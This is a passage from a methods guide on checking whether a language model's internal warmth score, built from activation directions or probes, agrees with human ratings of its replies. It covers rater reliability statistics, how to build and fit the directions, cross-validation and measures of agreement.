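Suppose two readers each call 50 of 100 replies warm and agree on 80 of them. If they had labelled at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on half on average, so κ is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. On a seven-point scale, plain κ ignores the size of a disagreement, so it treats a 6 and a 7 as no closer than a 1 and a 7. Weighted versions count smaller disagreements as partial agreement.

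Krippendorff's α compares disagreements:

α = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same reply, and the expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set. For the 15 ratings in the table above, these are 3.20 and 6.57, so α is 0.51. This is lower than the ICC(2,1) of 0.58 partly because the table is small. α works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can be used for categories or ranks by replacing the squared difference with another measure.

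*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) recommends κ for yes-or-no judgements by two distinct groups, such as raters in two countries, and α for interchangeable raters on an ordered scale. The ICC is better for the averaged seven-point ratings in the warmth protocol because one form of it applies directly to averages.

### Why similar texts lower the figures

All of these coefficients depend on the texts as well as the readers. In the worked example, T was 2.25. Suppose the same three readers, with the same habits and carelessness, rated replies so alike that T was only 0.5. ICC(2,1) would fall from 0.58 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.85 + 0.75) = 0.24. The readers are no worse, but their errors are now large compared with the differences they are trying to detect.

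The same thing happens with κ. If two readers again agree on 80 of 100 replies, but each now calls 85 of them warm, chance agreement rises to 0.745 and κ drops from 0.60 to 0.22.

In *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), three annotators rated a model's replies in emotional conversations on five-point scales. All three gave the same rating to 67.5% of replies when judging whether a reply contained internal contradictions, and to 63% when judging whether its emotional tone matched the situation. Yet κ between pairs of annotators was only 0.37 to 0.58 for contradictions, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for tone. Chebrolu and colleagues attribute the low values to the difficulty of spotting contradictions in short turns. Another possible cause is that few of the replies contained any contradiction, so most ratings sat at one end of the scale.

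A reliability figure for warmth ratings of very warm and very cold replies does not apply to a chatbot's everyday output, so the protocol's ordinary replies should have a separate ICC.

### How many readers are enough

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating. Write r₁ for the reliability of one reader and r_k for that of the average of k readers:

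r_k = k·r₁/(1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

If one reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, averaging five readers' ratings gives a reliability of 1.5/2.2 = 0.68, and averaging ten gives 3.0/3.7 = 0.81. Doubling the panel again to 20 raises reliability only to 0.90.

| Reliability of one reader | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 20 | Readers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 76 |
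| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 23 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3 |

Wong and Paritosh checked the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. They collected 13 new ratings per pair from each of two separate groups of online workers. Agreement between the two collections was α = 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula's predictions, based on an ICC from only two ratings per pair, were close to the observed values for up to 13 raters. A pilot with a few ratings per reply can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many raters a study needs. Ten Hove and colleagues say that estimating an ICC accurately takes at least three raters per text.

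The prediction holds only for more readers of the same kind, so a pilot with trained counsellors cannot be used to predict how well a panel of clients will agree. Adding readers also does not fix an ambiguous question. If the members of a large panel disagree about whose warmth to rate, their average rating will be very stable but will combine ratings of two different things.

Training is another way to raise reliability. The three annotators in the study by Chebrolu and colleagues first rated 75 practice items and discussed their disagreements. The average ICC for the mean of the three was 0.77 on the practice items, 0.88 on the emotional conversations and 0.91 on a set of negotiations. Since the practice items were also negotiations, the rise from 0.77 to 0.91 is probably not due to easier texts. However, two of the annotators had reviewed their disagreements against the third's ratings,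 so part of the gain may come from those two learning to rate like the third. That is acceptable when the aim is to apply a definition, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to learn how a reply strikes ordinary users, who receive no such training.

With a fixed budget, more readers per reply means fewer replies. The 2,400 main ratings in the warmth protocol could cover 480 replies with five readers each instead of 240 with ten. If one reader's reliability is 0.30, the average of five readers would have a reliability of 0.68. The larger set could still give a better estimate of an overall correlation, because researchers can correct a correlation for unreliable ratings but not for having too few replies. Ten readers are the better choice if anyone will use the ratings of individual replies.

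### Two ranges from one study

Diallo and colleagues had people rate emotions in text from a steered model. They report intraclass correlations (ICCs) for a single rater and for the average of ten raters.

| Emotion | One rater, ICC(2,1) | Average of ten, ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Joy | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Fear | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Anger | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.71 |
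| Surprise | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The abstract describes inter-rater reliability as high (0.71 to 0.87), but that range covers only five of the six emotions. It excludes surprise, for which even the average of ten raters' scores is mostly noise. Steering barely changed how surprising the texts seemed, so there were few differences for the raters to agree on.

Reporting the range without the number of raters can also mislead anyone planning a new study. A developer who expects a reliability of 0.71 to 0.87 but hires only two annotators per reply would get roughly 0.39 to 0.60, estimated by applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the single-rater figures. The developer might also conclude that people largely see the same emotions in a text, when one person's rating predicts another's poorly.

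The higher range is still the right one for the study's own results, which are based on averages. The figures are also consistent with each other. For anger, the formula turns the 0.33 into 0.83 for ten raters, slightly above the reported 0.79. Small gaps in that direction are expected because Diallo and colleagues averaged ICCs computed separately for each of 19 prompts, and the formula gives slightly too high a result when applied to such an average. Each ICC covers texts ranging from unsteered to strongly steered. A chatbot's ordinary replies vary less, so ratings of them would probably be less reliable.

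With enough raters, the ICC for their average rating stops being informative. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people judged the accuracy of the same six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. For judgements of completeness, the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across four groups of raters, while the average-rater ICC rounded to 1.00 in every group. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both, because the single-rater ICC describes the rating process and the average-rater ICC describes the data that researchers use.

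The average-rater ICC also applies only to averaged ratings. Chebrolu and colleagues report it for three annotators, but their final scores were majority votes, or medians when there was no majority. Wong and Paritosh knew of no formula for the reliability of majority votes, so the best way to check such scores is to collect a second set of votes and compare the two sets.

### Cutoffs

Many papers describe the ICC with a word such as "poor" or "good". Diallo and colleagues follow a guideline by Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* also uses. The guideline rates values below 0.50 as poor, values from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, values up to 0.90 as good, and higher values as excellent. By this standard, the 0.71 for sadness is only moderate, and every single-rater figure in the study is poor.

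Other papers use other boundaries. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* credits Koo and Li with a different scale, on which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or above is excellent. *A systematic review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer* uses steps of 0.20 and calls 0.61 to 0.80 considerable. An ICC of 0.43, the single-rater figure for disgust, is therefore poor, fair or moderate, depending on the paper. Research on first impressions has an even more lenient convention. According to *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, people are considered able to perceive a trait if more than 10% of the variance in ratings comes from the person rated.

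These boundaries are conventions with no calculation behind them, and it is unclear whether a boundary meant for single ratings should apply to averages. Liljequist and colleagues hold that whether a value is good enough depends on what the measurement is for. One way to judge this is to convert reliability into the typical error in a reply's average rating, which is the standard deviation of the averages multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If the averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.81, the typical error is 0.44 points. A half-point difference between two replies then means very little, but the same ratings over 240 replies can show quite well whether an internal score correlates with perceived warmth.

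### Disagreement that is not error

Part of the text-by-rater variance, I, consists of stable differences in how people perceive the same thing, although the formulas above treat all of it as noise that averaging removes. Psychologists have measured these differences for faces and voices, using questions similar to those about warmth.

*Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) is the largest of these studies. It analysed 2.6 million ratings of 120 faces by 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated every face twice on one of 13 traits, which included caring, sociable and trustworthy. The repeated ratings made it possible to separate particular raters' reactions to particular faces (I) from residual error (E). On average, 10% of the variance came from the faces, 29% from raters' general tendency to rate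 high or low, and 16% from particular raters' reactions to particular faces. Country and region accounted for about 3% in all, and roughly 42% was residual.

In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) had German speakers judge short recordings of people saying "Guten Morgen". For gender, age and health, the part of the impressions that listeners shared was larger than the part specific to each listener. For friendliness and trustworthiness, which correspond closely to the two parts of warmth, the shared and individual parts were about equal. Both parts shrank when the voices varied less. These results give no reason to expect everyone to judge warmth alike, though text may well produce more agreement than a greeting of less than a second, since a reply to a grieving customer, for example, contains far more evidence of what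 the writer intends.

Averaging conceals such differences. Suppose five younger readers each rate a condolence 2 and five older readers each rate it 6. Its average is 4, the same as that of a bland reply that all ten readers rated 4. A high ICC(2,k) doesn't rule this out, because it only means that another panel with the same mix of readers would produce similar averages. Averaging can also hide that an internal score matches one group's ratings much better than the other's. Suppose the score correlates at 0.8 with the younger readers' averages and at 0.2 with the older readers', and the two sets of averages vary equally and correlate with each other at 0.5. The score's correlation with the overall average is then (0.8 + 0.2)/√3 ≈ 0.58.

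Researchers can test for a group difference by comparing panels. If one reader's reliability is 0.30, the average ratings from two random panels of five should correlate at about 0.68. If the averages from a younger panel and an older panel of that size correlate at only 0.50, age probably affects the ratings. Researchers have to arrange in advance for enough readers from each group to rate every reply. Diallo and colleagues, for instance, assigned five women and five men to each prompt.

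A statistical model can do the same thing more flexibly by splitting the text-by-rater variance into a part shared within groups and a part specific to individuals. Hester and colleagues did this for country and region. Reactions to particular faces that were shared within a country or region made up about 1% of the variance, compared with 16% for individual reactions, so knowing where a rater lived barely helped predict which faces that rater would find caring. Location could matter more for text because politeness conventions differ between languages and countries, but researchers shouldn't assume that a few demographic groups will explain most of the disagreement.

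That finding is also one of the better arguments for averaging, because if most differences in perception are individual, there may be no small set of group averages that could replace the overall one. Single ratings are noisy, and a model of each reader's taste needs many ratings per reader to separate taste from error. An internal score is also one number per reply, so it can't match several conflicting orderings at once. Wong and Paritosh list modelling individual raters among the alternatives to averaging, but note that averaging and similar ways of combining ratings remain very popular.

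The argument against averaging ratings is that no one reads a reply as the average reader does. If individual differences account for as much of perceived friendliness as shared judgement does, a chatbot tuned to the average will seem too cold to some clients and too friendly to others. Lavan and Sutherland similarly argue that voice researchers' habit of analysing only average ratings led to theories that explain why listeners agree but not why they differ.

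The average rating is still the best main standard for checking a warmth score, provided that the researchers also report results for any groups they had reason to expect would differ. They can also use the standard deviation of each reply's ratings to flag divisive replies. With ten readers, the standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter of its value, so a new set of readers should rate any reply with an unusually wide spread before the researchers conclude that it divides opinion.

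## Building the internal score, with and without human ratings

An internal warmth score needs a direction in activation space. Researchers can find one without human ratings by prompting the model to write warmly and coldly and comparing its activations. Once they have ratings, they can instead fit the direction to the warmth readers perceived. The two methods can give different directions. A correlation between the score and the ratings is weaker evidence that the score is valid if researchers used the same ratings to build it.

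### A direction from contrast prompts

Contrast prompts are paired instructions that ask a model for a trait and for its opposite, such as "Answer with warmth and care" and "Answer in a cold, distant way". The model answers the same questions under both instructions, so the two sets of replies differ in the trait more than in the subject. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies such directions to models that write and score short answers, uses five wordings of each instruction and 20 questions. Researchers run each finished reply back through the model, record the activations and average them over the reply's tokens. The trait direction is the average difference between the two sets. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds a direction for altruism, gives the formula for one layer:

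v = (1/n) × Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

The sum runs over n pairs of replies. Pᵢ is the averaged activation of the reply that shows the trait, and Nᵢ is the averaged activation of the reply that shows its opposite. In a toy model with three numbers per activation, if the warm replies average (5, 3, 4) and the cold replies average (3, 2, 2), then v = (2, 1, 2). The score of a new reply is the projection of its activation onto v.

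Because this method uses no human ratings, any ratings collected later provide an independent test. But the wording of the prompts defines the trait. If the cold prompts produce insults, v runs from hostility to friendliness and may not separate neutral replies from caring ones. Researchers can avoid choosing an opposite by comparing each trait with many others. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They calculated each emotion's direction by taking the average activation for its stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions.

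### Choices that change the score

Seemingly minor decisions can greatly change a direction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) cites work by Jeong in which implementation choices could reduce the agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 to 0.03.

The choice of layer has the most visible effect. *The Assistant Axis* uses the middle layer, Sofroniew and colleagues use one about two-thirds of the way through, and *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28. No fixed depth works for every model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) built emotion directions at nearly every layer of two open models and compared their main axis with human ratings of valence. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the model and passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B,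 which has 42 layers, it peaked early. With one of the paper's two sets of stories, it then fell close to zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. For that model and those stories, a score built two-thirds of the way through would have found almost no valence axis. Information about valence was probably still present in another direction, because the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed between those layers.

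Averaging the score over all the reply's tokens is a sensible default because readers rate the whole reply. Sofroniew and colleagues started their average at the 50th token, by which point a story's emotion should be apparent, but a 30-word reply would end before then. The average should exclude tokens from the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, and emotion scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The scores just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the average over its first 20 tokens, so a single token can predict much of what follows, but it cannot reflect a change of tone halfway through. Using the highest-scoring token is riskier still, since Hollowell found that at least 52% of emotion directions peaked on tokens that express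 no concept.

Cosine similarity divides the projection onto v by the length of the activation, so it measures only how closely the activation's direction matches that of v. For v = (2, 1, 2), the activations (4, 1, 3) and (8, 2, 6) project to 5 and 10, but both have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary replies from every activation shifts all projections by the same amount, which leaves their correlation with ratings unchanged, but it can change the order of the cosines. Researchers should therefore state which score they use and whether they subtracted an average.

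A further step removes variation that has nothing to do with the trait. Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the principal components of the activations. These are the directions along which the activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. They kept enough components to explain half the variance, p₁ to p_K, and removed them from each emotion direction u:

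v = u − Σ (u·p_k) p_k

The p_k have length 1, so the result has no projection onto any of them. Removing these components made the scores less erratic from token to token but did not change the main findings. The step needs care for warmth, because a component of neutral dialogues might reflect politeness, and removing it could remove part of the trait.

Finally, researchers often use an LLM judge to discard replies that ignored the instruction. *Persona Vectors in Games* keeps a pair if the altruistic reply scores at least 50 out of 100 and its opposite scores below 50. Scores of 51 and 49 would pass, although two such replies hardly differ. A stricter filter gives a cleaner contrast but makes the direction depend on extreme replies and on how the judge scores the trait. Researchers should never use the filter to choose replies for the human test.

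### Deas and McKeown's warmth and competence probes

Researchers can also train a probe on the traits they ask a model to portray. Deas and McKeown did this for warmth and competence in three models, Llama-3.1 (8B), Llama-3.2 (1B) and OLMo-2 (7B). They used 131 words for high or low warmth, such as "friendly" and "vicious", and 104 for high or low competence. They asked each model to write messages to a helpful chatbot from a user with either one of these traits or one warmth trait and one competence trait. Each model wrote ten messages for each individual trait and for every pair in both orders, for a total of 274,830 messages per model.

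The same model then processed its own messages, and the researchers trained separate warmth and competence probes on the activations at each layer. The probes used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability:

P(warm) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The label came from the requested word, so a message written for "friendly" counted as warm regardless of its content. Deas and McKeown used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the messages into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. At the best layers, the probes reached 80 to 90% accuracy for warmth and 75 to 85% for competence. Performance peaked at or before the middle of each model and then declined slowly. At most layers, the probes did better than a classifier that used only word counts.

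The probes were also more accurate than the models' own answers, which is a good reason to prefer activations to a model's self-report. When the models were asked whether the author of a message seemed warm or cold, their answers matched the requested trait for 62 to 81% of messages. When the message was presented as the user's own and the user asked for the model's impression of "me", the answers matched only about half the time, because the models called at least 96% of the users warm.

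The human check was separate from the probes. For each model, the researchers drew 81 pairs of messages that differed in requested warmth and 81 that differed in requested competence, holding the other trait constant. For example, they compared a "friendly and unintelligent" message with an "unapproachable and unintelligent" one. The four annotators answered on a four-point scale. The researchers then reduced these answers to a choice between the two messages, which gave the κ of 0.75 already mentioned for warmth and a κ of 0.60 for competence (an appendix gives 0.73 and 0.62). If the choices were evenly balanced, the main figures would correspond to matches on about 88% and 80% of pairs. On 60 pairs that all four annotators judged, Krippendorff's α for the choices was 0.78.

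These results support the labels, but nobody compared the probes' scores with the annotators' judgements. Both could match the labels well without matching each other well. Suppose readers sorted single messages into warm and cold and matched 88% of the labels, while a probe matched 85%. If the readers and the probe differed from the labels on separate messages, they would match each other on only 73%. If the probe differed from the labels on every message where the readers did, they would match each other on 97%.

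The cross-validation may also have been too easy. Each warmth word appears in the requests for 2,090 messages, so unless all the messages for a given word were kept in the same one of the five parts, the training and test messages were requested with the same words. The probe might then learn how a model writes a "vicious" user without learning what vicious and aloof users have in common.

Deas and McKeown checked the probes against the models' behaviour. Across 2,000 real opening messages from users, those with higher warmth scores tended to get responses that another language model rated as higher quality. The probes also gave lower warmth scores to tweets in African American Language, so dialect also affects the scores. Because all the training texts imitate messages from users, the probes score how the user comes across. A developer who wants to score a chatbot's replies would need to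 test the probes on replies or train new ones.

### Fitting a direction to ratings

With ratings of the actual replies, researchers can choose the direction that best predicts them. The standard method is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is the average human rating of reply i and hᵢ is its activation. The sum is the total squared error of the predicted ratings, and λ|w|² is a penalty on large weights. An activation in Llama-3.1 (8B) has 4,096 entries, while the warmth protocol supplies 240 rated replies. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce all 240 ratings exactly, including their random errors, and then predict new replies badly.

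If researchers first subtract the averages from the activations and the ratings, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

H is a table with one row per reply and one column per entry of the activation, and Hᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A toy example shows how this differs from subtracting averages. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a warm reply and −1 for a cold one, and the second is 1 for a long reply and −1 for a short one. Three warm replies have the activations (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and three cold ones have (−1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Readers rate every warm reply one point above the overall average and every cold reply one point below it, regardless of length.

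| Method | Weight on friendliness | Weight on length | Length weight ÷ friendliness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Ridge, λ = 20 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Length adds nothing to the prediction once friendliness is known, but the difference of averages still includes length because the warm replies happen to be longer. Ridge regression with a light penalty nearly removes it. Whenever the ratings take only two values, the regression direction approaches the difference of averages as the penalty grows. A very heavily penalised regression on "warm" and "cold" labels would therefore give the contrast direction.

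The penalty also depends on units. An entry with large values needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, so the penalty has little effect on it. Researchers usually avoid this by dividing each entry by its standard deviation.

When there are far fewer rated texts than entries, another option is to use only a few principal components. Researchers replace the 4,096 entries with, say, ten component scores and fit ten weights. If the columns of the matrix U are the components and β is the list of fitted weights, the direction in the original space is w = Uβ. Finding the components requires no ratings, so a developer can use thousands of unrated replies for that step.

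The largest components may have little to do with the trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, the components that distinguish characters explained only 19 to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. The top ten components of a chatbot's replies might therefore separate topics, such as refunds and recipes, and miss warmth. Components computed from a collection of trait directions are a better starting point.

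If readers compared replies instead of rating them, a pairwise logistic probe can use the choices directly. For replies A and B with activations h_A and h_B,

P(a reader finds A warmer) = 1/(1 + e^−w·(h_A − h_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with w·h in place of a separately fitted score for each reply. The model has no constant term, because swapping A and B must turn a prediction of 75% into 25%. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the fitted weights can also be used to score replies that nobody has compared.

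Working with differences also helps when both replies answer the same message, because much of the message's effect on the activations cancels out. The best-worst task in the warmth protocol supplies such comparisons. Sixty messages judged by ten readers give 600 judgements. Each judgement orders five pairs of replies, which makes 3,000 ordered pairs in total, but these cover only 360 different pairs, so the probe still needs a penalty.

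*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) uses "pairwise" in a different sense. Choi and Weber trained a separate logistic probe for each pair of emotions, such as joy and anger, on activations from Reddit comments that people had labelled. They used each probe's accuracy on held-out comments as a measure of the distance between the two emotions. The probes worked on single comments, and they kept only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B. That selection suits a study of how emotions are arranged, but it would inflate the result of a test against readers by removing the texts on which the model and readers disagree.

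### Keeping test replies out of the fit

A fitted score has to predict ratings that weren't used to fit it. In the warmth protocol, four replies answer each user message, and their activations have a lot in common. If three replies to the woman whose dog died are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, the probe can identify the message and predict the average of the other three ratings. All the replies to one message should therefore go in the same set. Researchers can also hold out an entire topic, such as bereavement, to test whether the score works on new subjects.

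Other steps can leak information too. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which predicts how similarly a model represents pairs of words, splits the vocabulary into 80% training and 20% test words and forms pairs only within each part. It also computes the averages for centring from the training words alone. The standard deviations, the principal components and λ should likewise be determined using only the training data.

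The choice of layer needs the same care because, when many layers are tried, some can correlate with the ratings by chance. Suppose a model has 30 layers, none of them carries any information about warmth, and their scores for 240 replies are independent. The typical correlation with the ratings would be within about 0.06 of zero, but the highest of the 30 would average about 0.13. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the highest chance correlation would be smaller in practice, but it grows quickly with fewer texts.

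Nested cross-validation solves this problem by choosing the layer within the training data:

1. Divide the 60 messages into five groups of 12, with two messages on each topic in every group. Set one group aside for testing.
2. Divide the other 48 messages into four groups of 12. For each combination of layer and penalty, fit the direction on three of these groups and predict the ratings in the fourth, until each group has had its turn.
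3. Choose the combination with the best predictions, and fit it again on all 48 messages.
4. Use the result to score the 48 replies in the group set aside, then repeat from the start with the next group.

After five rounds, every reply has a score from a direction that its own message did not influence. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, but if it jumps widely, such as from layer 5 to layer 25, there are probably too few data to support a choice. A contrast direction needs the same procedure if researchers use ratings to help choose its layer, but not if they fix the layer in advance, as Hollowell did.

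### Valence and arousal axes in Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues started with Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, and recorded the model's activation at each comment's last token. For each emotion, they calculated a direction by subtracting the average activation for neutral comments from the average for comments with that emotion. They then asked the model itself to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion's name from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers to three different prompts. They used ridge regression to predict these ratings from the leading principal components of the 27 directions, which gave a valence axis and an arousal axis.

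For Llama-3.1 (8B), a single component correlated with valence at up to 0.89 but with arousal at only 0.54. Using several components raised these correlations to 0.97 and 0.87. When the researchers replaced the self-reports with human ratings from Mohammad's NRC-VAD lexicon, the correlation for arousal rose to 0.95 and the one for valence stayed at 0.97. All of these values measure how well the axes fit the 27 emotions the researchers used to build them, and a good fit is easy with so few emotions.

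Their test on 44,728 rated words from the lexicon is more demanding. It used the axes fitted to self-reports, so no human ratings of valence or arousal had shaped them. The correlations given earlier, 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, are from the best layer for each. With so many words, choosing the best layer inflates the correlations very little by chance. The drop for arousal, from 0.87 on the fitted emotions to 0.23 on the lexicon, shows why a direction shouldn't be judged by the data used to build it. The lack of context for single words may also explain part of the drop.

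### Word norms for Claude and open models

Several studies in 2026 compared emotion directions with word norms, which are average human ratings of single words. Sofroniew and colleagues built their axes without ratings, by finding the principal components of the 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then compared the first two components with human ratings of 45 of the emotions from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian. The first component correlated with pleasure, or valence, and the second with arousal.

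Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following the original design. Van der Ben and colleagues used only nine stories per emotion, written by Apertus-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, and took human ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon. The table gives their results for the Gemma-4-E4B stories.

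| Study | Model | Layer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About two-thirds through | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B (base) | 31 of 46, fixed in advance | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Best for each axis | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Best for each axis | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result holds up well across models, but the arousal result is much less secure. With stories by Apertus-8B, the best arousal correlations in the two smaller models were 0.17 and 0.21, not far above what choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers could produce by chance. Hollowell's 0.67 is as high as the original, but he did not count the result as replicated because the arousal axis appeared only in the later layers and no longer matched the second component when he recomputed the components from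 the 45 rated emotions alone.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, a median valence correlation of 0.90, for models that process images as well as text. Each correlation is calculated from six emotions, so one or two of them can determine the result.

Even the strongest of these correlations is weaker evidence for an internal score than a correlation with ratings of generated passages would be, partly because much of the agreement may come from the words themselves. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model considers context. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise describe their correlations as a sanity check that a simple embedding model might also pass. Fitting to more words does not remove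 this problem. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) uses regression models trained on ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words, but those ratings still describe the emotion of each word by itself.

Averaging also hides how noisy the score is for a single text. Each emotion direction in Claude comes from 1,200 stories. Suppose a story's score is its true valence plus random error, and the error has nine times the variance of the true values. The score then correlates with true valence at only 0.32 for single stories, but at 0.996 for averages of 1,200. A counselling service scores one reply at a time, so it needs the single-text correlation.

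A list that runs from "terrified" to "joyful" also covers a far wider emotional range than a chatbot's replies, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. With only 45 words, the estimates are imprecise, and Hollowell's 95% confidence interval for valence is 0.54 to 0.85. Word norms are still an easy first check, since an axis meant to measure valence is unlikely to work on replies if it cannot separate "joyful" from "terrified". Sun and colleagues tested their axes on generated text with automatic scoring tools, and acknowledge that human evaluation of that text would have been stronger.

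### What fitting gains and what it risks

With enough ratings, a fitted direction should predict readers' ratings better than a contrast direction, because the regression can use anything in the activations that correlates with high ratings. Its predictions are also on the raters' scale, although their calibration needs a separate check.

The same freedom is a risk because the regression can use anything the activations encode, including a reply's length, topic and punctuation, and whether it uses the customer's name. If a company's template inserts the name into some replies and readers find those replies warmer, the regression will give weight to the name, even if the name plays no part in how the model produces a warm reply. This is useful to a developer who only wants to predict clients' impressions, until the template changes. But adding the regression's direction to the activations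 to make the chatbot warmer might only make it repeat names.

A contrast direction is tied more closely to how the model writes, because it captures what changes when the model writes warmly on request. This doesn't prove that the model uses the direction either. If warm replies are also longer, the direction will include length, as in the toy example. Only an intervention can show which parts of either direction affect the writing.

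Sun and colleagues found that the axes fitted to self-reports and to human norms had a cosine above 0.90 for valence but only above 0.65 for arousal, which allows an angle of up to about 50 degrees. Using human ratings therefore changed the arousal axis more than the valence axis. Both versions of each axis came from the same components, so they are more alike than two independent fits would be.

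Researchers can also combine the methods by changing what the penalty discourages:

Σ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ|w − c·v|²

Here v is the contrast direction, and c is a multiplier that the regression fits along with w. The penalty now applies to departures from the contrast direction, so w moves away from it only where doing so improves the fit to the ratings enough to outweigh the penalty. With few ratings or a large λ, w stays close to c·v.

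The safest course for the counselling service is to build the contrast score and choose its layer before looking at any ratings, then fit a second score to the ratings with nested cross-validation. It should compare both scores with readers' ratings on the same held-out replies. If the fitted score matches the ratings much better, the service can use it to monitor replies, but it should look for the text features behind the improvement before using that direction to change how the chatbot writes.

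## Measuring agreement between score and ratings

The counselling service could simply correlate the internal scores with the average ratings of its 240 replies. The correlation will be too high if the instructions to be warm or cold produce most of the agreement, and too low if the ratings are noisy. A defensible result takes a few more steps, which also show how far off an individual score is likely to be.

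### Preparing the table

The analysis starts from a table with one row per rating, which makes 2,400 rows for the warmth protocol. Each row gives the reply, the user message it answers, the instruction behind it, the reader, the rating and the reply's internal score. For correlations, researchers should reduce the table to one row per reply by subtracting each reader's average from that reader's ratings and then averaging the ten ratings of each reply. Each score appears in ten rows, so correlating scores with ratings in the full table would treat 240 replies as 2,400 and greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Researchers still need the full table to estimate reliability.

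Researchers should plot the scores against the ratings before calculating anything. A plot can reveal two separate clusters, a curve, or a single extreme reply that accounts for the whole correlation. They should also have written down the main analysis in advance, for example the correlation over the 120 ordinary replies with the contrast score at a fixed layer. Someone who chooses afterwards among two scores, several statistics and several subsets can nearly always find a result that makes the agreement look strong.

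### Four measures of agreement

Suppose five replies have internal scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and average ratings of 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6. Both sets average 4.

The ordinary correlation, named after Karl Pearson, is

r = Σ(s − s̄)(y − ȳ)/√(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where s is a score, y is a rating, and s̄ and ȳ are their averages. Here r is 19/√(50 × 10) = 0.85.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks. The scores have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the ratings have ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so ρ is 0.90. ρ would be the same whether the highest score were 5 or 500. *GPTScore* (2023), which tests automatic evaluations of text against human judgements, uses both r and ρ, since ρ captures any consistent rise, not only a straight line. A large gap between the two suggests outliers or a curve. For the valence projections of Sun and colleagues, ρ was 0.69 and r was 0.71, so outliers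 and curvature probably had little effect.

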